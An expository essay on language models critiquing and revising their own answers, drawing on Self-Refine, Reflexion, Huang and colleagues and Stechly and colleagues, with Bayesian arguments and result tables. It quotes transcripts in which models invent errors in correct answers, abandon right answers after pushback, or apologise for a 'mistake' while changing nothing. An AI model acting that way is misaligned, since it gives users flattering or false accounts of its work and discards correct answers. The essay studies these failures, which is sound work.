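# Language models' self-criticism: when a correction persuades without resting on evidence

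## What self-critique is and how it can mislead

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Self-critique is text in which such a model assesses its own answer. The same model writes both the answer and the review, so no separate reviewer is needed, and the review often reads like the work of a careful colleague. Developers use self-critique in prompts, in software agents and to make training data. But a review can read well, and can change the answer, even when nothing in it depends on whether the answer was right.

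In an invented exchange, a user asks how many posts a straight 30-metre fence needs, with a post every 3 metres and one at each end. The model answers 11, which is correct because ten gaps need eleven posts. The user types "Please check your answer." The model writes that it made an off-by-one error by counting the end post twice. It apologises for the confusion, changes its answer to 10 and gives its confidence as 98%.

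Off-by-one errors are common in fence problems, so the critique sounds like something a competent checker would say. But it is a false critique, one that reports an error in a correct answer. The change of answer is a capitulation, which means that the model gave up a correct answer after criticism. Only a request to check and the text the model wrote in response came between the two answers, and the user could have typed the same request after a wrong answer.

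### The critique-and-revise loop

The usual way to organise self-critique is a loop of drafting, criticising and revising, with a rule for when to stop. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave it a form that people still cite. It needs one model, three prompts and no training:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

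Here $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is the current draft, $fb_t$ is the feedback on that draft, each $p$ is a prompt with worked examples, and $\|$ means joining texts end to end. $M$ is the same model throughout. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal that the draft needs no more work.

The right-hand sides contain the task, the prompts and the model's own earlier text, but no term for the correct answer or for any measurement. Anything the second pass adds must therefore come from $M$, just as the first pass did. The second pass could still help, since spotting a mistake may be easier than avoiding one, which was the hope behind the method.

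Madaan and colleagues found that having models repeatedly critique and revise their own output raised scores by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. The preference score for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its mathematics score barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The weak point was the feedback step. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was that everything looked good, although it had solved only 74.8% of the problems. Even if all its objections had been to wrong answers, it would have missed about three-quarters of the wrong answers. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, scores rose by more than 5 points.

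*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, describes a related loop for agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection step turns the score into a written lesson. The lesson goes into a memory of one to three entries, which the actor reads before trying again. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, this method scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. In a suite of simulated household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.

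*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent for household devices that still uses the Reflexion loop, with a memory of at most three reflections. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider family of methods, using a coding agent as an example. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages, criticises its own work and revises. Developers may later collect its successful and failed attempts and train the next version on them. In Constitutional AI (2022), a model judges its outputs against written principles, and those that pass become training data. A bad critique that gets through such a filter can affect every later answer, not just the one it would spoil in a chat.

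### Who decides that the answer is wrong

In both Reflexion and the fence exchange, a model writes about its own mistakes, but they differ in how a mistake is identified. In Reflexion's household tasks, a hand-written rule triggered reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. For questions drawn from Wikipedia, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the reference answer. On both kinds of task, the model only had to explain the failure, not detect it. The programming tasks relied partly on the model's own judgment, because an interpreter ran the code but the model wrote the unit tests, and a wrong test will fail a correct program.

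*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes correction with outside feedback from what it calls intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises an answer using only its own judgement, with no tool or reference answer. Outside feedback may come from a person, a search engine, another model or a program. The best kind is a sound verifier, an external check that accepts an answer only if it is correct.

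Doubts about self-correction took shape in late 2023 in a paper by Huang and colleagues. One of their objections was that Reflexion and another early method had used reference answers to decide when to stop. The loop therefore revised only wrong answers, so its score could hardly go down. When Huang and colleagues removed the reference answers, self-correction could lower accuracy.

Another complaint was that the first prompt was less clear than the feedback prompt. One Self-Refine task required a text that used 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt never clearly required all of them, while the feedback prompt asked which were missing. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, the original prompts produced texts that covered 53.0% of the words at first and 61.1% after self-correction. Adding a line to the first prompt telling the model to include all the words raised initial coverage to 81.8%, and self-correction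 then lowered it to 75.1%. So some of the improvement credited to "reflection" came from instructions that the model should have had from the start.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and reached the same conclusion. They found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself through prompting alone in general tasks. They found that self-correction did work when reliable outside feedback was available, when developers had fine-tuned the model for it on a large scale, and in a few tasks unusually well suited to it, such as questions whose answer is a list of items the model can check one by one.

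### The four outcomes of a review

A model's answer can be right or wrong before it reviews its work and right or wrong afterward, so there are four possible outcomes. Huang and colleagues published GPT-3.5 transcripts that illustrate two of them. One problem asks how much a man spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and they are on sale at four for $5.00. The model correctly answered $75. When told to find problems with its answer, it correctly restated the cost as $2.50 a day, but then multiplied by 15 (the number of four-packs) instead of 30 (the number of days), apologised, and changed its answer to $37.50. In another problem, about the cost of gift bags for a party, the model had subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18. Given the same instruction, it found the mistake and corrected its answer to $24.

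Counts from a real experiment show why all four belong in the record. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions, replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and recorded the final choice. The pushback here comes from a user rather than the model itself, but the results of self-critique can be recorded the same way. The counts below are calculated from the rates for one model, OLMo-2 7B, on 500 school science questions.

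| Before | After | Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right kept | 334 |
| right | wrong | right lost (capitulation) | 49 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong kept | 74 |
| wrong | right | wrong repaired (repair) | 43 |

The model repaired 37% of its wrong answers and lost only 13% of its right ones, and it still ended six questions worse off, because it had far more right answers to lose. (With 500 questions, a difference of six is well within chance.) Lee puts this as a formula. If $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $c$ the share of wrong answers repaired and $k$ the share of right answers lost, then

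$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

and the challenge helps only when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For OLMo-2 that threshold is 74.2%, and the model started at 76.6%. The better a model already is at a task, the more discriminating its second thoughts have to be.

A study of reconsidering needs to count both the right answers a model loses and the wrong answers it repairs, because either count alone would show only harm or only benefit. Another of the models, Qwen3-4B, repaired 12.3% of its wrong answers on a broad exam when its reply was limited to 96 tokens, but its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change too small to distinguish from noise. With 1,024 tokens, it repaired 43.2% and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

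### How this differs from sycophancy

A related problem is sycophancy, a word that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) use in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* for responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. They asked five AI assistants "Are you sure?" after their answers and counted separately how often the assistants admitted a mistake and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one. One of the five, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of the questions.

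In both failures, the model gives the response that the situation seems to call for. It tends to concede when a user objects and to report a problem when told to find problems. This habit may well come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 checkpoints from five model families and found that the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects is largely absent before that training and present in every checkpoint after it. They studied users' objections, not self-critique, so it is only a reasonable guess that failed self-critique has the same origin.

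Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call a response sycophantic only if the user gives a cue that expresses or implies a belief or preference, the response shifts toward that cue, and the shift reduces what they term epistemic integrity (roughly, grounding in truth and evidence). "Please check your answer" implies no belief about fence posts, so the invented exchange doesn't meet the first condition. "Find problems with your answer" is a harder case, since it presupposes that there are problems, and leading questions count as cues on their account. But in an automated loop the instruction is a fixed string sent after every draft, and there may be no user with a view to flatter. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word "sycophancy" back to ancient Greece and argue that its historical sense, insincerity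 calculated for personal gain, assumes a human agent with motives.

A sycophantic model gives in to someone else's objection, but in self-critique the model has to write the objection to its own answer. The refine step then takes that objection as input, as the third equation above shows. Because the input now contains what looks like a specific reason to change the answer, a model that keeps its answer when a user says only "I disagree" could still be persuaded by its own critique.

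### Three kinds of update

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgement shifts toward the user's, from social sycophancy, where the model offers praise, validation or soft wording but its judgement need not change. Describing how a model responds to its own critique requires a similar distinction, plus a category for justified changes of mind.

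Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its output, such as the 98% in the fence exchange. Internal confidence is a separate measure of certainty, which researchers estimate from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens or from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes.

An **evidence-based update** is a change of answer or confidence caused by something more likely to occur if the old answer was wrong than if it was right. Suppose the model had first answered 10 posts, then run a short program that counts the positions from 0 to 30 metres at 3-metre intervals. The program prints 11, so the model revises its answer. The same output would have confirmed a first answer of 11.

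An **unsupported update** is a real change of answer or internal confidence whose cause does not depend on which answer is right. The fence exchange would be an example if, after the critique, the model's token probabilities really did favour 10, and the model multiplied the price of a post by 10 when the user next asked for the total cost. The change would then be sincere, which here means only that the text matches the model's internal state, but its cause would be unconnected to the number of posts the fence needs.

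A **performed update** is text that expresses doubt, insight or correction while the model's answer or internal confidence stays the same. In an example from Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly added up three flocks of sheep to 260. When told to find problems with its answer, it wrote an apology for "the mistake in my previous response", repeated the same sums, got 260 again, and described its "updated response" as free of problems. A reader who skims the transcript will believe the model caught and fixed an error, although only the wording changed.

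Performed updates, in which a model concedes an error but keeps its answer, can be common. In Lee's run on the broad exam, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its full-length replies with a concession but gave up 19.7% of its right answers. Counting every concession as a change of answer would have overestimated its capitulations several times over. A model can also drop a right answer without apologizing, so counting apologies can miss real changes.

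Whether an update rests on evidence is a separate question from whether it improves the answer. Imagine a model that reverses its answer every time on a true-or-false quiz. It corrects every wrong answer without using any evidence, and it also makes every right answer wrong. The gift-bag transcript is less clear-cut. The critique named a real error, which seems to suggest that it rested on evidence, but the same instruction to the same model also produced the confident nonsense about yogurt. To know whether the error prompted the critique, we would need to know what the model writes about gift bags when its first answer is $24.

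## When a second look counts as evidence

The gift-bag critique would count for a lot if the model wrote nothing like it about correct answers, and for almost nothing if it wrote such critiques about right and wrong answers alike. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on the difference. Let $R$ mean that the answer is right, $W$ that it is wrong and $O$ that the critic objects. In odds form the rule is

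$$\frac{P(R \mid O)}{P(W \mid O)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(O \mid R)}{P(O \mid W)}$$

The fraction on the left is the odds that the answer is right once the critic has objected. It equals the odds before the review times the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the critic objects to right answers divided by the rate at which it objects to wrong ones. The same rule holds if $O$ means the exact wording of one critique instead of any objection. Tone, length and detail then count against the answer only to the extent that they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

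### Two critics with the same prose

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions of some kind correctly, so the odds that its answer is right are 4 to 1 before any review. An indiscriminate critic objects to 90% of the wrong answers and 85% of the right ones. Its objection multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.90, which gives about 3.8 to 1, or a probability of 0.79. A discriminating critic also objects to 90% of the wrong answers, but to only 10% of the right ones. Its objection multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.90, which lowers the probability to about 0.31.

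The two critics may write the same sentences. Either could report that the model counted the end post twice, and a reader who sees only one critique can't tell what the critic would have written about a correct answer. Testing only on wrong answers wouldn't distinguish the critics either, because both catch nine errors out of ten.

A review that raises no objection is also evidence, and the same rule applies to it. The table shows how confident a rational reasoner should be after each result, and what its average confidence would be for its right answers and for its wrong ones.

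| Critic | After an objection | After no objection | Average, right answers | Average, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate (90% of wrong, 85% of right) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Discriminating (90% of wrong, 10% of right) | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

The discriminating critic pulls right and wrong answers far apart. The indiscriminate one leaves them where they were, whatever it writes.

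### The average cannot move

Imagine 100 answers, 80 of them right, going past the discriminating critic. It objects to 18 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, which makes a pile of 26. The other 74 answers pass, and 72 of those are right. Confidence should now be 8/26 in the first pile and 72/74 in the second. Averaged over all 100 answers it is 0.80, exactly where it began. It could hardly be anything else, because the critic has only sorted the answers, and the same 80 are right after the sorting as before. For any critic at all,

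$$P(R) = P(O)\,P(R \mid O) + P(\text{no } O)\,P(R \mid \text{no } O)$$

A rational reasoner's expected future belief equals its present belief, which is called the martingale property. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the same idea another name and adds that the balance concerns the size of an update as well as its direction. The discriminating critic, for example, raises confidence by about 17 points in 74 cases out of 100 and lowers it by about 49 points in the other 26. A reasoner can therefore know that a check will probably leave it more confident, even though it can't expect to gain or lose confidence on average.

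That is enough to rule out a good deal. If a reasoner is 80% sure of its answers and expects self-critique to leave it 60% sure on average, something is wrong now, before any critique exists. Either it should already be 60% sure, or it should discount what it writes when it criticises itself. The martingale property doesn't settle which. The first answers may have been overconfident and the review a cure, or the first answers may have been fine and the review a way of talking itself out of them. Only a comparison with the correct answers can decide. Passing the test proves little as well, since a reasoner that never changes its mind about anything passes it perfectly. (As a statistical check on many answers the property is still useful, and He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, built one for language models.)

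The property also explains why a criticism isn't evidence when the critic would have objected to any answer. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, complained in 1631 that the courts took both fear and calm in prison as proof of guilt. A reaction can't be evidence of guilt if the opposite reaction would count as evidence too. A model told to find problems can make the same mistake, calling a short answer unjustified and a long one overcomplicated. Each criticism sounds reasonable alone, but a reader who knows the model will make one or the other has no reason to become less confident in the answer when it does.

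### Learning by thinking

So far, the critic has been a separate source of new information, like a thermometer. In self-critique, the same model processes the same question again with no new information from outside, but its second look can still sometimes be evidence.

Self-critique can provide evidence without any new outside facts, because a reasoner can learn something by working through a problem. A bookkeeper who adds up a column of figures twice uses the same figures both times, but she doesn't know the second total until she works it out. If it differs from the first, she learns that at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, a language model that has guessed the number of fence posts in a problem can learn something by listing them one by one. It does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out the steps can produce a result that it didn't have when it first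 answered.

Standard probability theory doesn't model this well. It requires that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. As *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner would never have been in doubt about the fence. The prior of 0.80 in the worked example makes sense only for a reasoner that hasn't had time to work out all the consequences of what it knows, and for that reasoner a check may be worthwhile. *Logical Induction* contrasts the digit, which a reasoner can work out by thinking, with the result of a coin toss it hasn't seen.

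Philosophers and statisticians had noticed this gap long before. I. J. Good, a statistician who also wrote about computer chess, used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone. A chess player's estimate that White will win changes as the player looks further ahead, although no piece has moved. In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed loosening the law about implication so that it applies to people only once they have established that $A$ implies $B$. Someone can know $A$ and know that $A$ implies $B$ without having inferred $B$.

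If beliefs may change through thought alone, perhaps they may also drift in a predictable direction, and the martingale property would then be a rule for ideal reasoners only. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy and sell at its own prices. It counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited appetite for risk can make unlimited profits from it. The authors describe an algorithm that meets this standard and prove, among much else, a theorem they call "No Expected Net Update":

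$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ is the probability the reasoner gives a sentence $\phi_n$ on day $n$, $f(n)$ is some later day, and $\mathbb{E}_n$ is what the reasoner expects on day $n$. $\approx_n$ means the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In market terms, if the price were sure to be higher tomorrow, traders would buy today and push it up at once. Such a reasoner may learn a lot by thinking, but in the long run it can't expect thinking to raise or lower its belief on average.

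The guarantee is weak in practice. It holds only as the number of days grows without limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call their algorithm impractical. Nobody has shown that a language model is anything like a logical inductor, and the theorem doesn't determine what a reasoner should believe about a single case, such as the fence, at a given time. But it does show that learning by thinking doesn't excuse a belief that shifts in the same direction after every review.

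The same paper has a result on self-trust that is even more relevant to self-critique. Roughly, on the condition that it will later assign a sentence a probability above 95%, a logical inductor assigns that sentence at least 95% now, even if it otherwise considers the sentence unlikely today. (Garrabrant and colleagues state the theorem in a way that avoids paradoxes from sentences about the inductor's own future beliefs.) The inductor defers to its later probabilities because they change only for good reasons. People who prefer a language model's second answer because it came second are assuming the same about the model. This has been proved for logical inductors, but for a language model someone has to measure how often the second answer is better than the first.

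### A recount and a restatement

The objection refutes the claim that self-critique can never be evidence, though self-critique must still be judged by the likelihood ratio. A recount of the fence posts is evidence because it would probably have given a different number if the first answer had been wrong. But a model can write "I counted the end post twice" without counting anything, and unless it does so more often after wrong answers than after right ones, the sentence is not evidence about the number of posts.

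The value of a second calculation as evidence depends on whether it can go wrong independently of the first. Suppose it contradicts 10% of right answers through its own errors. If it uses a different method, it might also contradict 90% of wrong answers, which makes it as good as the discriminating critic. Agreement between the two calculations then raises confidence from 0.80 to 0.97. If it uses the same method, it may be just as long but repeat the first calculation's mistake in 80% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, and so contradict only 20% of wrong answers. Disagreement should then lower confidence from 0.80 to 0.67, and agreement should raise it only to 0.82.

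Pure repetition is at the far end of that scale. *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) separates the probability of a statement from the trust a learner places in it as an input, meaning how far the learner lets it change its beliefs. At zero trust the learner's beliefs stay the same, and at full trust the learner absorbs the statement completely, so hearing it again has no further effect. Repetition is dangerous between these extremes because each hearing moves the learner further. If two independent pieces of information support the same claim and the learner gives each half trust, it ends up three-quarters of the way to full trust, because the second covers half of the remaining distance. A third takes it to seven-eighths. That increase is reasonable for three independent witnesses, but it is a mistake when the three statements are paraphrases of one witness's testimony.

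A critique-and-revise loop makes this mistake more likely, because each round puts the earlier critiques back in front of the model. If the second critique only rewords the first, the model still has only one objection, though it appears twice in the transcript. Richardson notes a similar effect in training, where the number of times an example appears in the data often unintentionally acts as a measure of trust in it. That is one reason developers remove duplicates.

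### Arguments written after the conclusion

Some critiques contain separate, accurate points but still carry little evidence because of how the critic chose them. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Some signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds, but none is conclusive. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer. The arguer first writes at the bottom of the page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in favour of B and none in favour of A. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs on both boxes before writing down a probability. Different signs would have changed the inquirer's conclusion but not the arguer's, which depended only on which owner paid more.

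The prompt "Find problems with your answer" fixes the conclusion that there is a problem before the model has looked at anything, and the model then has to supply reasons for it. The model isn't necessarily lying, since every step it complains about may really be a little unclear. But if it would have found something to complain about in any answer, the existence of complaints shows only that it was asked for them.

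*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) offers a fair reply to this in Bayesian terms. Making a convincing argument takes work, and for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources can't make one. A convincing argument is therefore more likely when the claim is true, which makes it evidence even if the arguer chose the conclusion first. This is correct, but the strength of the evidence depends on how much harder it is to argue for false claims than for true ones, which varies with the arguer and the audience. A proof that passes a strict checker is very hard to fake, but a plausible paragraph about off-by-one errors is easy to write for almost any counting problem, so its likelihood ratio will be close to one unless the reader does the count.

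A reader who does the count is examining the thing itself, not just the argument about it. A hired arguer can still point out a stamp the buyer missed, and the buyer can go and look at it. Similarly, a critique that names a particular step, such as a multiplication by 15 where the problem gives 30 days, can be useful however the critic arrived at it, because someone can check the step and the check then provides the evidence. Yudkowsky warns against using his point to dismiss any argument at all, since it is easy to call any opponent a clever arguer and keep one's existing beliefs.

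### Doubt about the reasoner

A model may also lower its confidence without finding any fault in its answer, because it has reason to doubt its own reasoning. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes this kind of reason from ordinary evidence. People who learn that they are exhausted, that someone has drugged them, or that other competent people disagree with them have higher-order evidence, which bears on how well they reasoned and only through that on their conclusion. Ordinary evidence, such as a new weather forecast, may require someone to become less confident of sun tomorrow without suggesting that they reasoned badly before. Definitions of higher-order evidence vary, and an uncontroversial one is hard to find, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*.

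In the standard case, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. Ground control then radios that she may be short of oxygen, which impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. The message has no bearing on how much fuel she has, but it seems reckless for her to stay as sure as she was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes one approach, in which people treat themselves like measuring instruments and match their confidence to their expected reliability. On this approach, if pilots in her condition do no better than chance at such calculations, her confidence should fall to about a half.

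Oddly, this means that if her calculation was flawless, she has to give up a conclusion that her evidence fully supports. Christensen accepts that the most rational response to such a warning can violate some epistemic ideal. Other philosophers object that a good argument doesn't stop being good because someone has been warned about the person making it.

Whoever is right, higher-order doubt can't justify what the model did in the fence exchange. If models of its kind solve only 60% of such problems, it had a reason to lower its confidence from 98% to 60%, but no reason to change 11 to 10, because a poor record doesn't favor any other particular answer. The record was just as poor before the user typed the request, so the model should have included it in its first estimate. A model that lowers its confidence for general fallibility every time someone asks it to check is counting the same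 fact repeatedly. The request itself would be evidence if users typed it more often after wrong answers, but not if a loop sends it after every draft.

The pilot can't test her own judgment by redoing the sum, because the lack of oxygen would affect the second attempt as much as the first. Ground control could redo it for her. A model that checks its own arithmetic by redoing it has the same problem, unless the second pass uses a method that doesn't share the weakness.

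### When revising raises accuracy

Good evidence against an answer is still not a better answer. Lee's formula for pushback from a user applies to self-critique too. With $a$ again the accuracy before the review, but $c$ now standing for the capitulation rate and $r$ for the repair rate, the review loses a share $ac$ of all answers and gains a share $(1-a)r$, so it helps only if

$$(1-a)\,r > a\,c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{r}{c} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

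The fraction $a/(1-a)$ is the prior odds in Bayes' rule. At 80% accuracy, $r$ must exceed $4c$, so a review that loses 5% of the right answers must repair more than 20% of the wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, $r$ must exceed $19c$, so even a review that repaired every error would lower accuracy if it lost more than about 5.3% of the right answers.

Suppose the model replaces its answer whenever a critic objects, and let $q$ be the chance that the replacement for a wrong answer is right. With the discriminating critic, $c$ is 0.10 and $r$ is $0.9q$, so revision raises accuracy only if $q$ is above 0.44. On true-or-false questions, $q$ is 1 and accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. On open-ended problems where the model finds the right replacement only 30% of the time, accuracy falls to 77.4%, even though the objections are strong evidence of error. After an objection on these problems, the old answer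 has a 31% chance of being right and the new one only about 21%, so the model should keep the old answer and report low confidence in it. With the indiscriminate critic, the same policy lowers accuracy from 80% to 30% even on true-or-false questions.

A model can miss the threshold even though its changes of answer carry some information about which answers were wrong, as OLMo-2 7B did in Lee's experiment. Accuracy can also rise when the changes carry no such information. If a model gets only 40% of a set of true-or-false questions right, replacing every answer with a coin toss will raise its accuracy to 50% on average.

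Since the threshold depends on the accuracy of the answers under review, the developer's choice of which answers to send back can matter a great deal. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and review makes 20% of the right answers wrong and corrects 40% of the wrong ones. Reviewing everything makes 160 right answers wrong and corrects 80 wrong ones. If the developer can pick out 200 doubtful answers, only half of them right, and the same rates apply, reviewing just those makes 20 right answers wrong and corrects 40 wrong ones.

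## Experiments in which models review their own answers

The early experiments that used the answer key to decide when to stop were in effect asking models to revise only their wrong answers. Correct answers could not be changed to wrong ones, so self-correction looked far more effective than it was.

### With and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues tested two versions of the review loop on three sets of questions: GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop ended as soon as an answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model reviewed every answer and decided for itself whether to keep it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

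| Model | Questions | First answer | Review, stopping at the right answer | Review of every answer, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose when the answer key was used and fell when it wasn't. Some of the falls are too small to mean much, since HotpotQA had only 100 questions and GPT-4 answered only 200 in each of the other sets. But GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on CommonSenseQA, which had 1,221 questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often seem somewhat relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer can push it towards one of them.

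Self-criticism may also explain less of the gains with the answer key than it seems to. CommonSenseQA gives five options, so a model told twice that it is wrong could try two of the remaining four at random and correct half of its errors. GPT-3.5 corrected 57%, which is not much better. Guessing doesn't work on GSM8K, but GPT-3.5 still corrected about 35% of its wrong answers there with the key. This suggests that the model could often find the right answer on another attempt but needed the key to identify which answers were wrong.

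The prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can fairly be criticized for telling the model to find problems, so Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wording with two other models. When GPT-4-Turbo was asked only to verify its answer and explain, its score after two rounds was half a point lower on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a difference of one question out of 200 on each test. With the same prompt, Llama-2 lost about 20 points on each.

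Review also requires extra calls to the model, which a developer could instead use to generate new answers. One common method is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most frequent answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues compared this method with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers to GSM8K. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. The debate reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a simple vote among nine responses reached 88.2%. Comparing the debate only with a single answer would have made mutual criticism look successful.

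Experiments from this period used only a few models, and newer ones have since replaced them all. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024), another test of self-reflection, based its main results on one version of GPT-3.5 and two datasets, with additional checks on LLaMA-2 and Mixtral.

### GPT-4 as its own verifier

One reason to expect self-review to work is that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, a program may have to search for a long time to colour the points of a graph so that no two linked points share a colour, but it can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether checking is also easier for GPT-4. They doubted it would be, because if a model works by something like approximate retrieval, how hard a task is for an algorithm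 may have little to do with how hard it is for the model.

One set of experiments used problems whose answers a program can check with certainty. The tasks were Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24; graph colouring; and Blocksworld, which involves planning how to stack blocks into a given arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld uses the same planning problems but replaces the familiar words about blocks with unrelated ones, such as "succumb" for an action, so the model can't rely on them.

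In the loop, GPT-4 proposed a solution to a problem, then checked and criticised that solution in response to a separate query. If it accepted the solution, the loop ended. Otherwise, it received a new prompt containing the critique and all the earlier attempts and critiques, for up to 15 rounds.

Stechly and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's check with a sound verifier. In different versions, the verifier reported only that the answer was wrong, named the first error, or listed every error. In the simplest version, GPT-4 got no feedback and received the original question repeatedly, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer or the tries ran out. The table shows how many of 100 problems each version solved.

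| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier: "wrong" | Verifier: first error | Verifier: all errors | Re-asking, 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The problem is clearest in graph colouring, where GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings (95.8%) and 93.5% of invalid ones. Its objections therefore carried no information about whether a colouring was valid. GPT-4 behaved like the indiscriminate critic in the worked example, but worse. The loop discarded valid solutions, continued, and usually ran out of rounds with an invalid one. GPT-4's overall accuracy in judging colourings, 72.4%, hides this problem, since a critic that rejected every colouring would have scored 76.4%. On Mystery Blocksworld,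 GPT-4 rejected 97.1% of valid plans and 99.5% of invalid ones.

GPT-4 was a much better critic of ordinary Blocksworld plans. It rejected 15.5% of the valid ones and 81.4% of the invalid ones, and self-review raised the score from 40 to 55. This is an exception to the paper's general conclusion that self-critique makes performance worse. In Game of 24, the critic was about as good, rejecting 20.7% of valid answers and 89.6% of invalid ones, but the score fell from 5 to 3. That difference of two problems could easily be chance. One possible explanation for the lack of gain is that Stechly and colleagues measured the critic on 1,000 puzzles of mixed difficulty but tested self-review on only 100 harder ones.

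The written critiques also contained errors. In graph colouring, GPT-4 complained about links that didn't exist and misreported the colours of points. In Game of 24, it calculated the correct value for 81.6% of the expressions that equalled 24 but marked only 79.1% of them as correct, so it sometimes rejected an answer after calculating its value correctly.

With a sound verifier, re-asking the same question worked roughly as well in three of the four tasks as sending back a list of errors. It also used far fewer tokens because the prompt never grew. With 25 tries, re-asking solved 42, 44, 72 and 14 problems in the four tasks. A vote among 15 answers with no verifier solved only 6, 14, 42 and 4, hardly better than one answer. So most of the improvement came from making many guesses and having a reliable way to recognise a good one. A developer who saw only the full system, with its detailed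 critiques, could easily have attributed the improvement to the critiques.

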